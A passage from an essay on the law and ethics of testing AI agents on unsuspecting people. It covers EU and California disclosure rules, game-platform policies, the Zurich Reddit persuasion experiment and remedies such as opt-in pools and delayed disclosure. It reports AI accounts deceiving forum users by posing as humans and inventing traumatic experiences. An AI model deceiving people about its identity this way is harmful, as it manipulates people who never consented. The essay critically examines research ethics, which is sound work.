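The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent built for one experiment and then retired would probably be exempt, even if the experiment deceived people. But Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, says that the Act's duties apply if the system or its outputs are also used outside research.

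The Act separately exempts testing a product before release, but this exemption explicitly excludes tests in real-world conditions. A company that tries out a future AI sales agent on European customers therefore can't avoid Article 50 by calling the trial research. Opt-in blinding may not satisfy Article 50 either, because participants are told only that some of their partners may be AI, not which ones, and a debriefing comes too late. For certain high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, the Act also requires participants' informed consent to pre-release tests in real-world conditions.

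The Zurich experiment ended more than a year before Article 50 applied. Anyone who repeated it now with European users could argue that their system existed only for research. A critic could reply that its output stayed on a public forum, where thousands of people read it for ordinary reasons. Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission expects the reviewer to examine the substance, so checking only for harmful content might not qualify.

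#### California

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to encourage a purchase or influence an election vote by deceiving them about the content of the communication. Anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

The law doesn't cover a ladder agent, because it sells nothing and seeks no votes. Most of the Zurich replies would also be outside the law, because changing someone's opinion about teachers' pay is not influencing an election. But the law has no exemption for research. If Luo and colleagues repeated their sales experiment through a shopping website, using an undisclosed chatbot could violate the law. Their original telephone calls would not, because the law covers only online communication.

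California has since added rules for particular uses. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are built to meet people's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user would take it for a human. Video game bots are exempt if they can discuss only the game, so a version of Cicero limited to Diplomacy would probably be exempt even if the law otherwise applied. AB 489 forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. That might cover an AI posing as a trauma counsellor, depending on what licence it claimed.

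### What platforms allow

For most game accounts, the platform's rules matter more than the law. Blizzard's licence agreement bans software that plays its games automatically unless Blizzard has authorised it, as it did for DeepMind's AlphaStar. Ma and Wang say that pressing the key named by their Hearthstone agent is a feature of the game's official plug-in. That makes it less clear that they breached the agreement, but it doesn't mean that their opponents consented.

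Lichess, a free chess site, lets programs play openly through accounts marked "BOT", which people can challenge but don't meet through ordinary matchmaking. It bans secret computer help on other accounts. Under these rules, a researcher can run a disclosed evaluation against volunteers but would need the site's cooperation to run an undisclosed one. Poker sites generally ban bots outright because opponents lose money to them.

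A platform can permit a test that its users haven't consented to. Blizzard runs the servers, so it could probably have let AlphaStar onto the ladder without asking anyone. Breaking a platform's rules doesn't by itself show that a test harmed anybody, but the rules shape what users expect. Someone who posts on a forum that bans undisclosed AI therefore has a better complaint than someone on a site that announces AI players.

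### The argument for undisclosed tests

People who defend undisclosed tests usually claim that the risk is low, that no other design would answer the question, and that telling people afterwards makes up for the deception. All three claims are stronger for a game ladder than for a forum like r/ChangeMyView.

#### Is the risk low?

A participant in a game risks losing the match, some rating points and perhaps half an hour. Most would have spent that time playing a stranger anyway, so it is wasted only for those who would have refused to play an AI.

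The loss of rating points depends on whether the AI's own rating is accurate. Under the common Elo system, a player's rating changes after each game by

$$\Delta r = K\,(S - E),$$

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the chance of winning that the two ratings imply, and *K* sets the size of the steps. With *K* = 32, losing to an equally rated opponent costs 16 points, and beating one earns 16. If the AI's rating is right, its opponents therefore lose nothing on average. But suppose a new account has the same rating as its opponents and really wins 80% of the time. Each opponent then loses 32 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 9.6 points per game on average. A strong agent does most of this damage while it is climbing.

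Another risk on a forum is that someone who has survived abuse may confide in an account that claims the same experience, then learn that the experience was invented. The University of Zurich called such risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, told her followers that manipulating people without their consent "is not 'low risk'" and that the forum's response showed real harm. People were upset, but their anger doesn't show how many of them were hurt by the replies themselves, and nobody appears to have measured that.

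Low risk doesn't settle whether consent is needed. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service, so people must be told about the risks even when they are low. On this view, the researchers took a service that participants had a right to refuse. A player who objects to helping a technology company for free has a reason to refuse even if the game would do them no harm.

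#### Is there no substitute?

The Zurich researchers said that disclosure would have made their study "unfeasible". The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Using copied posts is only a partial substitute, because it can't show how the original posters would have responded.

Live conversations with consenting participants come closer to what the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from all participants without telling them whether their partner was a human or an AI. But their trials couldn't show how people behave on a forum they chose to join, when they aren't being paid to talk.

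Undisclosed field tests provide extra evidence, but a researcher has to show that it is worth having. The main claim, that AI can persuade people, didn't require an undisclosed test. A precise estimate of how well AI persuades unsuspecting forum users might require one, and would matter most to platforms trying to stop undisclosed AI accounts. Reddit could have helped with such a study if the researchers had asked. They may have expected Reddit to refuse, but that didn't justify not asking.

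In games, the need for complete secrecy depends on what testers want to learn. They can get a rating that reflects normal play from players who opted in and don't know which game is against the AI. They need complete secrecy mainly to learn how people behave when they have no thought of an AI.

#### Does telling people repair the wrong?

Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't restore the choice not to take part. It can still give people some control, as Meta did when it asked Cicero's opponents for permission to publish their conversations.

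Debriefing also reaches fewer people than the test did. The Zurich researchers told the moderators, who told the forum about six weeks later. Some original posters had probably left by then, and people who had read the comments without replying may never find out. A ladder trial has fewer bystanders, so usually only the opponent needs to be told, and the server can send them a message.

Debriefing can spread distrust. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group at Cornell University that studies online communities, asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, honest users face suspicion because of an experiment they had nothing to do with. Economists worry about the same loss of trust among participants, but here it could affect a whole community. That risk is a reason to count distrust among the harms before running the test,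 but not a reason to stay silent afterward, which would leave people trusting accounts they shouldn't.

That downside is probably small on a ladder with a few hundred AI games among millions, but it would grow if every laboratory ran its own trial.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Opt-in pools

Asking people for consent in advance answers the central objection, and it need not spoil the test if AI opponents are rare. If a player expects one game in a thousand to be against an AI, their belief that any particular opponent is an AI (*b*) stays close to zero. A player who expects every second opponent to be an AI will start looking for signs.

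The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Let *p* be the share who opt in, and let the AI's average results against the two groups be *V*(in) and *V*(out). Testing only the first group gives an error of

$$V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}}).$$

Suppose half the players are casual and half are experts, and the AI wins 80% of its games against casual players but only 40% against experts. It would win 60% against everyone. If 60% of casual players opt in but only 20% of experts do, three quarters of the volunteers are casual and the AI wins 70%, which overestimates its win rate by 10 points. The formula gives the same error, since 40% of players opt in and the AI would win about 53% of its games against the rest.

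Testers can correct this error by giving each expert's games three times the weight, but they can't adjust for differences they don't know about, such as whether the experts who refused were also better at beating programs. The best protection is a high opt-in rate. If 90% of players agree, a 20-point difference between those who agree and those who refuse shifts the result by only two points. A notice inside the game, like the one Blizzard used, should reach far more people than a forum post asking for volunteers, which will mostly attract AI enthusiasts.

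Players should also be able to change their minds about taking part at any time, as Blizzard allowed. If people leave after a bad defeat, this creates a smaller version of the same bias, so testers should report how many left and when.

#### Refunded rating points

Returning points after the trial barely reduces its validity, because the games are already over. Testers can even announce this beforehand, because if one game in a thousand is against the AI, players still have to play every game as if the result counts.

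If players are promised a refund of rating points lost to the AI and know which game is against it, they have no points at stake and may lose deliberately, as happened in Obscuro's casual games. Refunds also can't undo every effect of a loss. A player who missed promotion may have met different opponents for weeks, and those opponents' ratings changed too. Starting the AI's account near its estimated strength is better because the AI then takes fewer undeserved points.

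#### Delayed disclosure

Waiting until the trial ends to disclose which players were AIs preserves the blinding. The burden on participants grows with the length of the trial, because someone who played on the first day may wait months to find out. If participants can't share what they learn with each other, testers can tell each one as soon as their own part is over.

Letting participants withdraw their data after debriefing can bias the results. Suppose an AI persuades 20 people out of 100. When they learn the truth, half of those it persuaded withdraw because they feel foolish, but only eight of the other 80 do. The measured rate then falls from 20% to 10 out of 82, or about 12%. Testers can't refuse withdrawals without making the debriefing pointless, but they can publish how many people withdrew. They could also ask permission in advance to keep a count of outcomes with no other data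 attached.

#### Paid panels

Paid participants can consent to everything, lose no rating points, and work on a site that the testers control. They are usually the sensible default for conversation studies. But they know they are in a study, and they may not care much about winning an argument or a game, though prizes can help.

A panel is also a selected group. People who answer surveys for money are easier to recruit than Diplomacy champions or grieving relatives, but an AI's results with them may not carry over to those groups. Testers could check by running a small opt-in trial in the real setting and comparing its results with the panel's. If the results agree, later versions of the AI could be tested only on the panel.

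#### Asking the community

When individual consent really would ruin a test, researchers can ask the people who run the community, or a sample of members who will then be left out of the test. They might ask whether members would accept a month of undisclosed AI accounts that don't invent traumas or profile people. People who are asked will be more suspicious, so the researchers should wait before starting and not announce the start date.

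The main drawback of asking a community for permission is that it may refuse. The Zurich researchers would have lost access to r/ChangeMyView and had to find a willing forum, whose members might be unusually relaxed about AI. This is opt-in bias again, at the level of whole communities, and the researchers would have had to report it as a limitation of their result.
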